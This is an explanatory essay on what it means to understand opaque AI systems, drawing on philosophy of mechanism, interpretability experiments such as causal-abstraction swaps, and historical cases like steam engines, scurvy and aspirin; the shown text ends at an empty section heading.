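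Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a program without these features would learn in a fundamentally different way. They suggest that reducing opacity, except by building interpretable algorithms from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". Their argument doesn't establish that much, because a broad pattern can be predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can predict which fox will catch which rabbit, but equations from the 1920s describe how predator and prey numbers rise and fall together. Stein and Raidl themselves recommend looking for coarser descriptions of this kind. People can also understand a trained network without knowing its history, just as a reader can understand the lamp's network without knowing its starting weights.

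### Five lenders

Suppose five lenders receive the same loan application. The first adds up points for five facts about the applicant, with weights fitted to past loans. The second uses a decision tree and answers up to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment this year. The third uses a forest of 500 such trees, answers ten questions in each, and takes the majority result. The fourth runs a neural network with 10,000 weights. The fifth sends the application to a language model with 32 billion weights on another company's computers and gets back a recommendation. The table compares what each lender's own analysts can know.

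| Lender's system | What the analysts can read | One decision by hand, at one step a second | Do the parts have a plain meaning? | Do the analysts know the overall rule? | Can they follow the training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-term score | Everything | 10 seconds | Yes | Yes, it fits on one line | Yes, the data usually give one best set of weights |
| Small decision tree | Everything | 3 seconds | Yes | Yes, it fits on a card | Yes, one question at a time |
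| Forest of 500 trees | Everything | About an hour and a half | Yes, each question does | Only as a vote of 500 trees | For any one tree, but hardly for all 500 |
| Neural network | Everything | About five and a half hours | Mostly not | No | They can rerun it, but often can't predict the result |
| Language model behind an interface | The text sent and received | About 2,000 years per token, if they had the weights | Mostly not, and they can't inspect them | No | No, the provider has the data and the program |

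Every question in the forest is as plain as those in the small tree, and an analyst could trace an application through it in an evening, but no one can say briefly what the 500 trees do together. With the bank's tiny network, by contrast, an analyst can work out the overall rule but has no name for one of the parts.

Only the language model is strictly a black box to the lender that uses it. The lender may not even know which version of the model answered or what instructions the provider added to the application, so it lacks what Creel calls run transparency. If the provider handed over the weights, the lender would have much the same problem as the neural network's owner, on a far larger scale.

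Link uncertainty does not depend on whether a lender uses a five-term score or a neural network. A five-term score that gave points for the first letter of the applicant's surname would be easy to read, trace and explain, but it would not help predict repayment. The neural network might use only income, debts and missed payments, and the lender can check independently how these relate to repayment.

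### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose?

All five systems may be equally opaque to the applicant. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. If a bank rejects a credit card application and says only that the system decided, the customer doesn't know the reasons, even if the bank could find them out. Müller calls this shallow opacity, because whoever runs the system could end it. He calls opacity standard when the bank's own analysts don't know how the system reached its result, and deep when they could not possibly know what it might do. A five-term score is at worst shallowly opaque, while a neural network is opaque to the analysts as well.

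What someone needs to know also depends on what they want to do. The applicant with the output of −0.025 would have got the loan if her debts had been 0.45 instead of 0.5. If she only wants to know what to change before applying again, that is enough, and she doesn't need to know what h₂ means. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank penalises people for staying at one address needs the rule for all applicants, and an engineer who has to correct the network needs to know which weights to change. By Humphreys's definition, the network can be transparent to the applicant and opaque to the regulator, because different elements are relevant to each of them.

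Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to whoever is responsible for a decision. When a reader asked whether the term also covers cars, phones and refrigerators, which most people don't understand either, he replied that it depends on the circumstances. Another reader pointed out that when a bicycle part or a batch of pasteurised milk fails, experts can usually trace the cause, even if the owner knows little about it. Schliesser worries that this may not be possible with language models. Investigators of a plane crash have flight recorders and the wreckage, but he sees no equivalent for a language model whose output has contributed to an accident. But a company that stores the input and the exact version of the model could record every activation and, unlike crash investigators, run the event again. It would still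 have the problem of Weinberg's tape, because it would have to find the cause in billions of numbers.

Whether an AI model is a black box depends on who is trying to understand it and why. If a lender sends loan applications to another company's language model, the model is literally a black box to the lender but not to the company, which can read the weights. Even so, the company's engineers may be unable to explain why the model recommended a refusal. Publishing the weights would help outside researchers study the model, but it wouldn't tell an applicant why the lender turned her down. A lender who only wants to know how often the model's recommendations are wrong can compare them with what borrowers later repaid, without the weights or an explanation.

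## What counts as understanding how a process works?

Engineers can read every weight in a language model and still be unable to explain its answers. A biologist would probably say they are missing the mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do.

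Machamer and colleagues give the example of how a signal gets from one nerve cell to the next. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, and the second cell's voltage changes. A list of the parts would not explain this, because the cells must also lie close together, the molecules must fit the receptors, and the steps must happen in the right order. Machamer and colleagues write such a process as A → B → C and locate the explanation in the arrows, which stand for activities. If nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation is incomplete at that step.

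People can understand how a process works without tracing it down to the smallest particles. Researchers in each field stop at parts they consider unproblematic. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out". Neurobiologists, for example, often stop at molecules and rarely ask about the quantum mechanics of a chemical bond.

An account of a mechanism can be incomplete without being wrong. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where the protein was assembled, but it had no step for putting the amino acids, a protein's building blocks, in the right order. Machamer and colleagues call an account with gaps like this a sketch. They call an abstract account a schema if biologists know how to fill in the details. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver describes a scale from sketches to a complete account of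 everything relevant.

But filling the gaps in an account doesn't make it true. In 1954 the biologist James Watson adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes. Each kind of amino acid would drop into a hole that fitted it, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond into a chain. This could have worked, and biologists already had evidence that RNA was involved. But they soon found that most of the RNA in cells was very similar from species to species, so its holes could hardly have produced such different proteins. Craver distinguishes how a mechanism could work from how it actually works. Watson had described only how one could work, and adding details about every hole would not have made his account true.

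Critics object that mechanistic theories of explanation are incoherent or trivial, or stray too far from what biologists mean by "mechanism". In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein thinks these disputes arise partly because people mix up mechanisms, representations of mechanisms and explanations. The same mix-up is easy to make with AI. A file of weights represents a network's parts and connections exactly, but that doesn't make it an explanation.

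### Three ways to describe a cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full understanding of any system that processes information requires three levels of description. He used a cash register as an example.

- At the computational level, we describe what the register does and why. It adds prices. Addition is the right operation because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and the order in which the cashier enters the items should not change the bill.
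- At the algorithmic level, we describe how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, add the right-hand column first and carry a one whenever the column reaches ten. Another register might use binary digits.
- At the implementational level, we describe the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as toothed wheels in an old register and transistors in a new one.

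Knowing one of these levels doesn't give us the others. Someone who knows only that the register adds can predict every receipt while it works properly, but can't explain why some totals suddenly come out ten pence too low. A worn tooth that no longer carries from the pennies to the next column can cause this error.

People seem to understand language models at all three levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that engineers understand the hardware, the software specifies a series of matrix multiplications, and the training objective defines the problem the model should solve. Yet the models have abilities that nobody could predict from this knowledge.

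The reason is that these descriptions are the same for everything the model does. Suppose a user asks it to total a shopping list. We can't tell from the objective "predict the next token" whether the model adds columns and carries, recalls sums it has seen, or estimates. We can't tell from the matrix multiplications either, because the model would use the same ones to write a poem. For the shopping list, the multiplications are more like the register's wheels than its rule for carrying. People lack a description, at Marr's algorithmic level, of the procedure the trained weights carry out.

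### Tests of understanding

Practical tests can check whether someone understands a machine, but people can pass all of them with less understanding than they seem to have.

| Test | What someone does with a cash register | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new cases | Gives the total for a basket that no one has rung up | Anyone who can add will pass, even if they have never seen the inside |
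| Predict an intervention | Says that 8 + 5 will come out as 3 if someone blocks the carrying lever | Two accounts may agree about the lever and disagree about a part that nobody has blocked |
| Repair a fault | Gets a broken register to add again | Replacing a scorched circuit board doesn't require knowing what the board does |
| Rebuild the process | Makes another machine that gives the same totals | Copying every part requires no understanding, and a new design may work differently inside |

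Interventions usually reveal the most about a system's internal workings. Of the two networks for the staircase lamp, one counted the raised switches and the other compared them. They behaved alike in normal use but differently after losing a neuron. Machamer and colleagues also count the results of such interventions as evidence for a proposed mechanism. If a prediction fails, researchers can look for the stage where their account went wrong and revise only that stage.

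Failing a test doesn't prove ignorance either. A physicist may know exactly how a roulette wheel works and still lose money on it, and a watchmaker with shaky hands may understand a watch she can no longer repair.

### Lazebnik's radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) uses repair as a test of understanding. He imagines how his colleagues would try to fix a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it is a box that should play music.

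They start by getting a grant to buy many identical working radios. They sort the components by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds that the music stops when he removes a certain wire. He learns that the wire connects the radio to a long extendable metal object, which he names the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios play without that object but need a graphite one, which becomes the Really Important Component. After a heated dispute, someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. A radio engineer would probably have recognised the two objects as aerials for different wavebands.

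Eventually the biologists have catalogued every component, every connection and the effect of removing each component. They can replace a burnt-out part with one that looks like the same part in a working radio. But some components need tuning, and a badly tuned component looks the same and has the same connections as a well-tuned one. Lazebnik thinks the biologists would fix a badly tuned radio only by luck.

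Lazebnik is nearly certain that a trained repairman could fix a broken radio, and he attributes the difference between repairmen and biologists to language. Engineers draw circuit diagrams with standard symbols and give each component's electrical values, so they can calculate what the circuit should do and recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page and connect it to everything else with arrows. Lazebnik wants them to adopt a formal, quantitative notation.

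Lazebnik's paper is a satire, not an experiment, and one detail slightly weakens its conclusion. He admits that his radio is still broken partly because he has lost its circuit diagram. A notation is most useful to people who already have a correct description to write in it. Neural networks show the limit of his proposal more clearly, because they come with an exact, quantitative notation. The formulas for the bank's tiny loan network contained no vague arrows, but nobody could say what its neuron h₂ stood for. Engineers can read a circuit diagram because they also have concepts such as "amplifier" for groups of components.

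### The microprocessor experiment

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), inspired by Lazebnik's essay, describes a real experiment on a harder case, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I computer, and an almost identical one was used in an early Atari games console. Engineers know its design at every level. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the modules that carry it out, such as an arithmetic unit and small stores called registers. The modules are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether neuroscientists' methods would produce a description like this.

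An earlier project had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out the connections of its 3,510 active transistors. A simulation based on this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, a more complete record than anyone can get from a brain. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on it and treated the three games as behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they studied only the first ten seconds of each game.

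Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong after a lesion, or damage to that region. Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
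| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The reported numbers add up to 3,511, one too many.) The chip's transistors do small jobs that any program may need, such as helping to add two binary digits. If only one of the three games happens to use a certain operation before its first picture, a transistor needed for that operation will seem to belong to that game. Someone who knew nothing about computers might then conclude that the 186 include "Donkey Kong transistors", though the chip has none. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already made this point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with no picture all have damage to the video card, so she learns that the card is necessary, but not how it works.

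Other standard methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

- A few transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists would call them tuned to brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had a direct role in setting it.
- The average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
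- Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one area helped to predict later activity in another. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, a store for results, but for *Pitfall* they missed the influence in the other direction.
- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for reading and writing memory. They could recognise these only because they already knew the design.

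Jonas and Kording had all the data, so they suggest other reasons for the failure. Starting a game uses many modules at once, so it is hard to tell from a failed start which job went wrong. Damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Their method for finding patterns could only add signals together, whereas transistors respond nonlinearly and the chip's functions form a hierarchy. They also had no hypothesis to guide them. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

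The simulation also shows a weakness in the rebuilding test. Its makers reproduced the chip well enough to run the games by copying the wiring, without needing to know what an adder was.

### Replies to the experiment

One reply is that brains are not like chips. According to NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, damage to neurons is more likely to change behaviour subtly than to stop it altogether, so maps of modules may teach us more about brains than about computers. The essay also mentions experiments that Jonas and Kording did not consider, in which researchers directly stimulate small groups of neurons and see which others respond. Jonas and Kording agree that results from a processor may not carry over to brains, but they argue that the chip should have been easier to understand because it is smaller and deterministic and has only one type of transistor.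 Their experiment refutes the idea that complete data would be enough for the methods to succeed, though it doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains.

Another reply is that they should have damaged several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried this on a small network that plays *Space Invaders*. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. Removing the neuron labelled 0 had little effect, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, so removing it alone had hidden its importance.

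To combine the results of many lesions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Put the parts in a random order and switch them on one by one. The Shapley value of part i is the average change in the score when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \text{average over all orders of } \big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big]$$

Here S is the set of parts that come before i, and v(S) is the score with only those parts working. Suppose a room has two bulbs, either of which is bright enough to read by. You can still read after removing one bulb, so judging by single lesions, neither seems to matter. But if the bulbs are added one at a time, a given bulb comes first and makes reading possible in half of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. By Shapley value, neuron 0 was the most influential in the network.

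The Shapley value corrects an error, but it still only scores how much each part contributes. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study the network's workings separately to learn that the most important connections let two neurons inhibit each other and themselves. A Shapley value for each of the chip's transistors would rank them more fairly, but nobody could tell from the ranking that some of them form an adder.

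*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by John Krakauer and colleagues (2017), argues that the best way to discover component processes and their algorithms is to carefully analyse tasks and the behaviour they produce. In Marr's terms, researchers should work out what the system computes before they look for the parts that do it. For the chip, that would mean comparing programs that need addition with programs that don't.

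Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods, but proposes testing them on neural networks. These networks resemble brains more than a processor does, and researchers can observe and change everything in them. But unlike the processor, they usually have no known design. To judge whether a method gives the right answer, researchers need a network whose procedure they have established in some other way, or one small enough to work out by hand.

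### Swapping values between two runs

Neural networks present the same problem as the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued information in networks' activations, and urges caution about drawing conclusions from its presence. A network may contain information that it never uses. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens.

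Causal abstraction makes this idea exact. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it works out a + b before adding c. The claim amounts to a small program, S = a + b followed by y = S + c, together with a statement of where in the network S is, say in neuron h. We can test it in three steps:

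1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the value of h. If the claim is right, this value stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the value of h with the saved one. The output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

If h merely happened to vary with a + b and the network did not use it, the output would stay at 6. In general, for a network N, a program P and any two inputs x and x′, the claim requires that

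$$N\big(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')\big) = P\big(x;\ S \leftarrow S(x')\big)$$

The arrow means "replaced by the value from the other run". If this equation holds for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to these changes just as the network does.

Three tiny networks show that a single pair isn't enough. Each has an output neuron that adds up the values listed in the second column. The last two columns give the output for (1, 2, 3) after a swap with another run. According to the claim, both outputs should be 12.

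| Network | Values that the output neuron adds | Value swapped as "a + b" | Other run (4, 5, 6) | Other run (4, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a + b, and c | a + b | 12 | 12 |
| B | a, and b + c | b + c | 12 | 6 |
| C | a, b and c | a and b together | 12 | 12 |

Network A works as claimed. In network B, the neuron the researcher picked actually holds b + c. It passes one test by coincidence, because all three numbers rise by 3 between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), but it fails with the other pair.

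Network C is a harder problem because it passes the test for every pair, yet it never adds a and b before adding c. The two swapped neurons hold a and b separately, and the output neuron adds all three numbers at once. If we swap the neurons for b and c instead, network C also passes as computing a + (b + c). So passing the test shows that the chosen neurons carry enough information to determine a + b, and that the rest of the network uses this information as the program requires. It doesn't show that the network computes a + b as a separate step, or that no other program fits. Researchers can rule out some rival explanations by testing a more specific claim, for example that a single neuron holds the sum.

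Even for network A, the test doesn't show how h gets its value. h may contain a further mechanism, which a researcher can test in the same way or leave as a black box. Swaps can also create combinations that never occur in normal use. For example, if we run a network that handles dates on 31 January but swap in the month from 14 February, it has to process 31 February. If it gives a strange answer, we would learn little about how it handles real dates.

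Researchers can rarely test every pair of inputs. They can if each of the three numbers is a single digit, because there are then only 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, which a computer can run through quickly. A language model has too many possible inputs, so they test a sample of pairs and report how often the claim holds. If it holds for 90 pairs out of 100, it may be a good approximation, but the network is doing something else in the other ten.

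## How have scientists and engineers explained processes they first used without understanding?

Miners pumped water with steam engines, sailors drank lemon juice and patients took aspirin long before scientists found out how any of these worked. Commentators on AI sometimes cite such cases, especially steam, to argue that neural networks are not the first technology people have used without understanding it. The cases differ considerably in how scientists found the explanation and in what went wrong before they did.

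### Steam engines before thermodynamics

In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Early engines turned only about 0.5% of their fuel's heat into useful work. In the 1760s James Watt measured the steam used by a model of the engine he was repairing and found that each stroke took several times as much as the cylinder could hold. The extra steam was reheating the cylinder after the spray had cooled it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. He patented the idea in 1769, and it cut coal consumption by more than half.

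Watt measured carefully, but he had no general theory of engines, and nobody else had one in 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot published his *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. Carnot wrote that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that people still tried to improve the engines "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from heat, and whether another fluid might work better than steam.

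His argument relies on an engine that can also run backwards, using work to move heat from a cold body to a hot one, as a refrigerator does. In modern terms, this reversible engine might take 100 joules of heat from a boiler, do 30 joules of work and pass 70 to a condenser. A hypothetical better engine would get 40 joules of work from the same 100 and pass on only 60.

1. The better engine spends 30 of its 40 joules on driving the reversible engine backwards.
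2. The reversible engine takes 70 joules from the condenser and returns 100 to the boiler, so the boiler loses nothing.
3. The condenser has lost 70 joules and gained 60, and 10 joules of work are left over.

A ship with this pair of engines could cross the Atlantic on the warmth of the sea. If that is impossible, no engine can beat a reversible one working between the same temperatures, whatever fluid it contains. With temperatures in kelvins, the greatest possible efficiency is

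$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the maximum efficiency is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Raising the steam to 200 °C increases it to 38%. Engineers could now see that hotter steam was worth the trouble, and that replacing water with alcohol would not raise the limit.

Carnot reached his conclusion while wrongly believing that heat was a substance, caloric, which passed through an engine without any loss. He would therefore have said that the 10 joules came from nothing. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project, Carnot's editor Robert Thurston thought that his reasoning holds whatever heat is. The conclusion does hold, but the argument needed a new premise after James Joule showed in the 1840s that work and heat can turn into each other. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) supplied that premise, the second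 law of thermodynamics, to rule out the ship. Rudolf Diesel later started from Carnot's theory when he planned a new engine, which he described in 1893. The engine he built departed from the plan, but it turned about 26% of its fuel's heat into work.

### How the navy lost the cure for scurvy

Scurvy makes gums swell and old wounds reopen, and eventually it kills. In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six treatments to twelve sick sailors, two men for each, and kept the rest of their diet the same. Lind, in *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, reported these results:

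| Daily treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | After six days one man was fit for duty, and the other was soon nursing the rest |
| A quart of cider | Some improvement after two weeks |
| Dilute sulphuric acid ("elixir vitriol") | Cleaner mouths, no other benefit |
| Vinegar | No remarkable change |
| Seawater | No remarkable change |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients | No remarkable change |

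The trial was tiny, and it is uncertain how much scurvy there was on the ship. According to the James Lind Library, Lind said that scurvy struck 80 of the 350 sailors. But Sutton (*Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'*, 2003) found almost no sickness on the muster roll until the ship returned to Plymouth, and suspects that naval officials did not welcome reports of illness.

Lind also had the wrong explanation. He thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion, as *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) points out, and he recommended heating the juice for hours to make a syrup that would keep for years. Hughes made the syrup from Lind's instructions and reports in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy* that half the vitamin C was lost during the heating and 87% was gone after 28 days in storage.

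The navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795. One ship had just sailed to Madras in 23 weeks without any scurvy, with each man receiving two-thirds of an ounce of juice a day. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two in the years from 1806 to 1810.

Around 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. People called the juice of both "lime juice", and the limes came from British plantations. According to Idle Words (2010), many people also believed that lemons worked because they were acidic, which made the sourer limes look even better. Lind's tests of vinegar and sulphuric acid had already provided evidence against that belief. Fresh lime juice was later found to be about a quarter as strong against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and the navy's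 juice had also lost vitamin C by standing in open tanks and running through copper tubing. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships now reached port before their crews could fall ill.

The men on George Nares's 1875 Arctic expedition took their lime juice but had severe scurvy by the end of the first winter. An expedition that left in 1850 with lemon juice had stayed healthy for two years. An Admiralty inquiry could not explain the difference.

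Doctors then looked for another cause, and many settled on poison in tainted meat. During an expedition from 1894 to 1897, men who ate fresh bear meat without lime juice stayed well, while a ship's crew who ate tinned and salted meat developed scurvy despite taking lime juice daily. Researchers then fed monkeys tinned meat, some of it from tins that had stood open for days. Only the monkeys that ate meat from the opened tins developed what looked like scurvy. An unsigned medical article, *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), described this evidence as persuasive and raised the possibility that lime juice was "a mere fetich".

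Both theories predicted that fresh meat would prevent scurvy, so its success couldn't show which theory was right. Unspoiled tinned meat could have been used to test them, because it contained no taint but very little vitamin C. Robert Scott came close to running this test on his first Antarctic expedition, where doctors inspected every tin for spoilage. His men still got scurvy, and Scott concluded that the taint could be too slight to smell or taste.

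Progress in explaining scurvy came partly by luck. In 1907 the Norwegians Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were studying a different disease and fed guinea pigs nothing but grain. Unlike most mammals, guinea pigs can't make their own vitamin C, and the animals developed something very like scurvy. Researchers could now remove one food at a time and measure how much of another would prevent the disease. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports such tests, in which preserved lime juice proved useless. In the same year Arthur Harden and Sylvester Zilva removed the acids from lemon juice and found that it still worked. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, says that most doctors accepted the deficiency theory by about 1920, though some held out until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932. Biochemists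 later found that the body needs the vitamin to make stable collagen, the protein that holds tissues together, which explains why wounds reopen in people with scurvy.

### Aspirin

In *Salisylic Acid as an Anti-Scorbutic* (1879), a Texas doctor named Lincecum recommended another treatment for scurvy and claimed "perfect success" in seven cases. Salicylic acid does nothing for scurvy, but it relieves pain and fever, and in 1899 the German company Bayer began selling a gentler version of it as aspirin.

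Nobody could say how aspirin worked until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane tested it on ground-up guinea-pig lungs. Lung tissue contains an enzyme that turns a fatty acid into prostaglandins, which are involved in fever, pain and swelling. When Vane added aspirin, the tissue made less prostaglandin, and larger doses had a larger effect. Indomethacin, a stronger drug of the same kind, worked at much lower concentrations. Morphine had little effect, as Vane would have expected of a drug that relieves pain in another way.

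In 1975 researchers in St. Louis found that aspirin permanently attaches a piece of itself to the enzyme. Most cells soon make more of the enzyme, but blood platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't because they have no nucleus. Each platelet stays disabled for the rest of its life, which is about ten days. This explains how a daily dose too small to relieve a headache can prevent clots. Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, had reported in 1950 that none of some 400 men he treated with aspirin had a heart attack. He had no comparison group, and few doctors took notice. The work on platelets gave researchers a better reason to run large trials. In a trial of more than 17,000 patients, published in 1988, aspirin reduced deaths in the five weeks after a suspected heart attack by about a fifth.

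Knowing the mechanism could also mislead researchers. In the early 1990s biologists found that the enzyme has two main forms, one of which helps protect the stomach. Companies designed painkillers that mainly blocked the other form. Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in 2004, after a trial in which it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. The form that Vioxx blocked also helps make a substance that limits clotting.

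### The nerve impulse

Luigi Galvani made dead frogs' legs twitch with electricity in the 1780s, and doctors used electricity to stimulate patients' nerves throughout the next century. A nerve impulse is a brief change in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre. In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the impulse, based on measurements from a squid nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode.

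In a living fibre the voltage changes the current and the current changes the voltage, all within a few thousandths of a second. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with an amplifier that held the voltage at a chosen value and recorded the current needed to keep it there. They found an early current into the fibre and a later one out of it. When they replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with a substance that can't cross the membrane, the early inward current disappeared. It therefore consisted of sodium, and the later one turned out to be potassium. For potassium they wrote

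$$I_K = \bar g_K\, n^4\,(V - V_K), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha(V)(1-n) - \beta(V)\,n$$

V is the voltage across the membrane, V_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow, and ḡ_K is how well the membrane conducts potassium when fully open. We can picture n as the chance that a small gate is open, with α and β as the rates at which gates open and close at a given voltage. The fourth power means potassium gets through only where four gates are open at once. When n is 0.5, the membrane conducts at a sixteenth of its maximum, so the current starts slowly and then climbs, as it did in the recordings.

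Hodgkin and Huxley's model is a grey box, like the model of the heated room. Its treatment of charge comes from physics, but α, β and the fourth power came from fitting curves. Even so, the equations predicted the speed of an impulse, which Hodgkin and Huxley had not fitted. Huxley spent about three weeks at a hand-cranked calculator and got 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in the squid's fibre was 21.2 metres per second.

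Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for the gates. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann pressed a fine glass tube against a muscle fibre and recorded the current through a single ion channel, a protein with a pore that snaps open and shut. Potassium channels later proved to have four matching parts, which fits the fourth power in the potassium equation, although Hodgkin and Huxley had noticed that a fifth or sixth power would fit their data slightly better. Their sodium equation treats the gate that shuts off the current as independent of the gates that start it, but later experiments showed that it is not. Pharmacologists can now target one type of channel. Suzetrigine, which US regulators approved in 2025, relieves pain by blocking a sodium channel found mainly in pain-sensing nerves.

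### General anaesthesia

The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in October 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently discovered that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed. The relation holds over a very wide range. Halothane, a later anaesthetic, is about 160 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide and takes effect at about 1/140 of the concentration.

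For decades many researchers inferred that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells, because anaesthetics that dissolve better in olive oil tend to be more potent. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a firefly enzyme in a fat-free preparation, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Proteins can have oily pockets too, so the correlation with olive oil did not show whether anaesthetics act on membranes or proteins.

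In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues changed one amino acid in a mouse receptor that quietens nerve cells. Mice with the change still pulled a paw away from a pinch when given propofol or etomidate, two injected anaesthetics that normally prevent this. The change made much less difference with inhaled anaesthetics, which seem to act on many proteins. Researchers still don't agree on how any of these effects lead to a loss of consciousness.

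### From regularity to mechanism

The scientists in these cases found a stable pattern, located where it arises, split the process into parts, changed a part to see what happened, and rebuilt the behaviour from what they had learned.

| Process | Regularity | Localisation | Decomposition | Intervention | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Burning coal drives a pump | Waste in the cooled cylinder | Stages of a cycle | Separate condenser | Diesel's engine |
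| Scurvy | Citrus cures it | Something missing from the diet | Acids and the rest of the juice | Guinea pigs on controlled diets | Synthetic vitamin C (1933) |
| Aspirin | It relieves pain and fever | An enzyme | Fatty acid, enzyme, prostaglandins | Drugs added to lung tissue | Drugs for one form of the enzyme |
| Nerve impulse | It has a constant shape | The fibre's membrane | Sodium and potassium currents | Fixed voltage, no sodium | Equations that produce an impulse |
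| Anaesthesia | Solubility in oil predicts the dose | Several receptors | Incomplete | Mice with an altered receptor | None yet |

The table makes the work look more orderly than it was. Lind intervened 160 years before anyone had an animal in which to look for the missing substance. Hodgkin and Huxley reconstructed the nerve impulse before anyone had seen an ion channel. Carnot hardly needed to know an engine's parts, because he worked out a limit that no arrangement of parts could exceed. His result does not describe a mechanism in the philosophers' sense and would not help anyone find a leaking valve, but it applies even to engines that nobody had yet invented.

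All of these processes worked before anyone could explain them. Aspirin relieved headaches as well in 1970, before its mechanism was known, as it did in 1972. Anaesthesia also became safer while it was still poorly understood. Bainbridge and colleagues (2012) combined studies from many countries and estimated that deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell from 357 per million operations before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Better monitoring and training probably account for much of the decline, since a doctor who sees a patient's oxygen falling can act without knowing how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness.

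People had no way to tell which changes were safe. The Admiralty thought it was buying the same cure from a different supplier. Scott chose seal meat because he was afraid of scurvy, but he boiled it repeatedly to make it lighter for his sledges, which destroyed its vitamin C.

### Is a language model like a steam engine?

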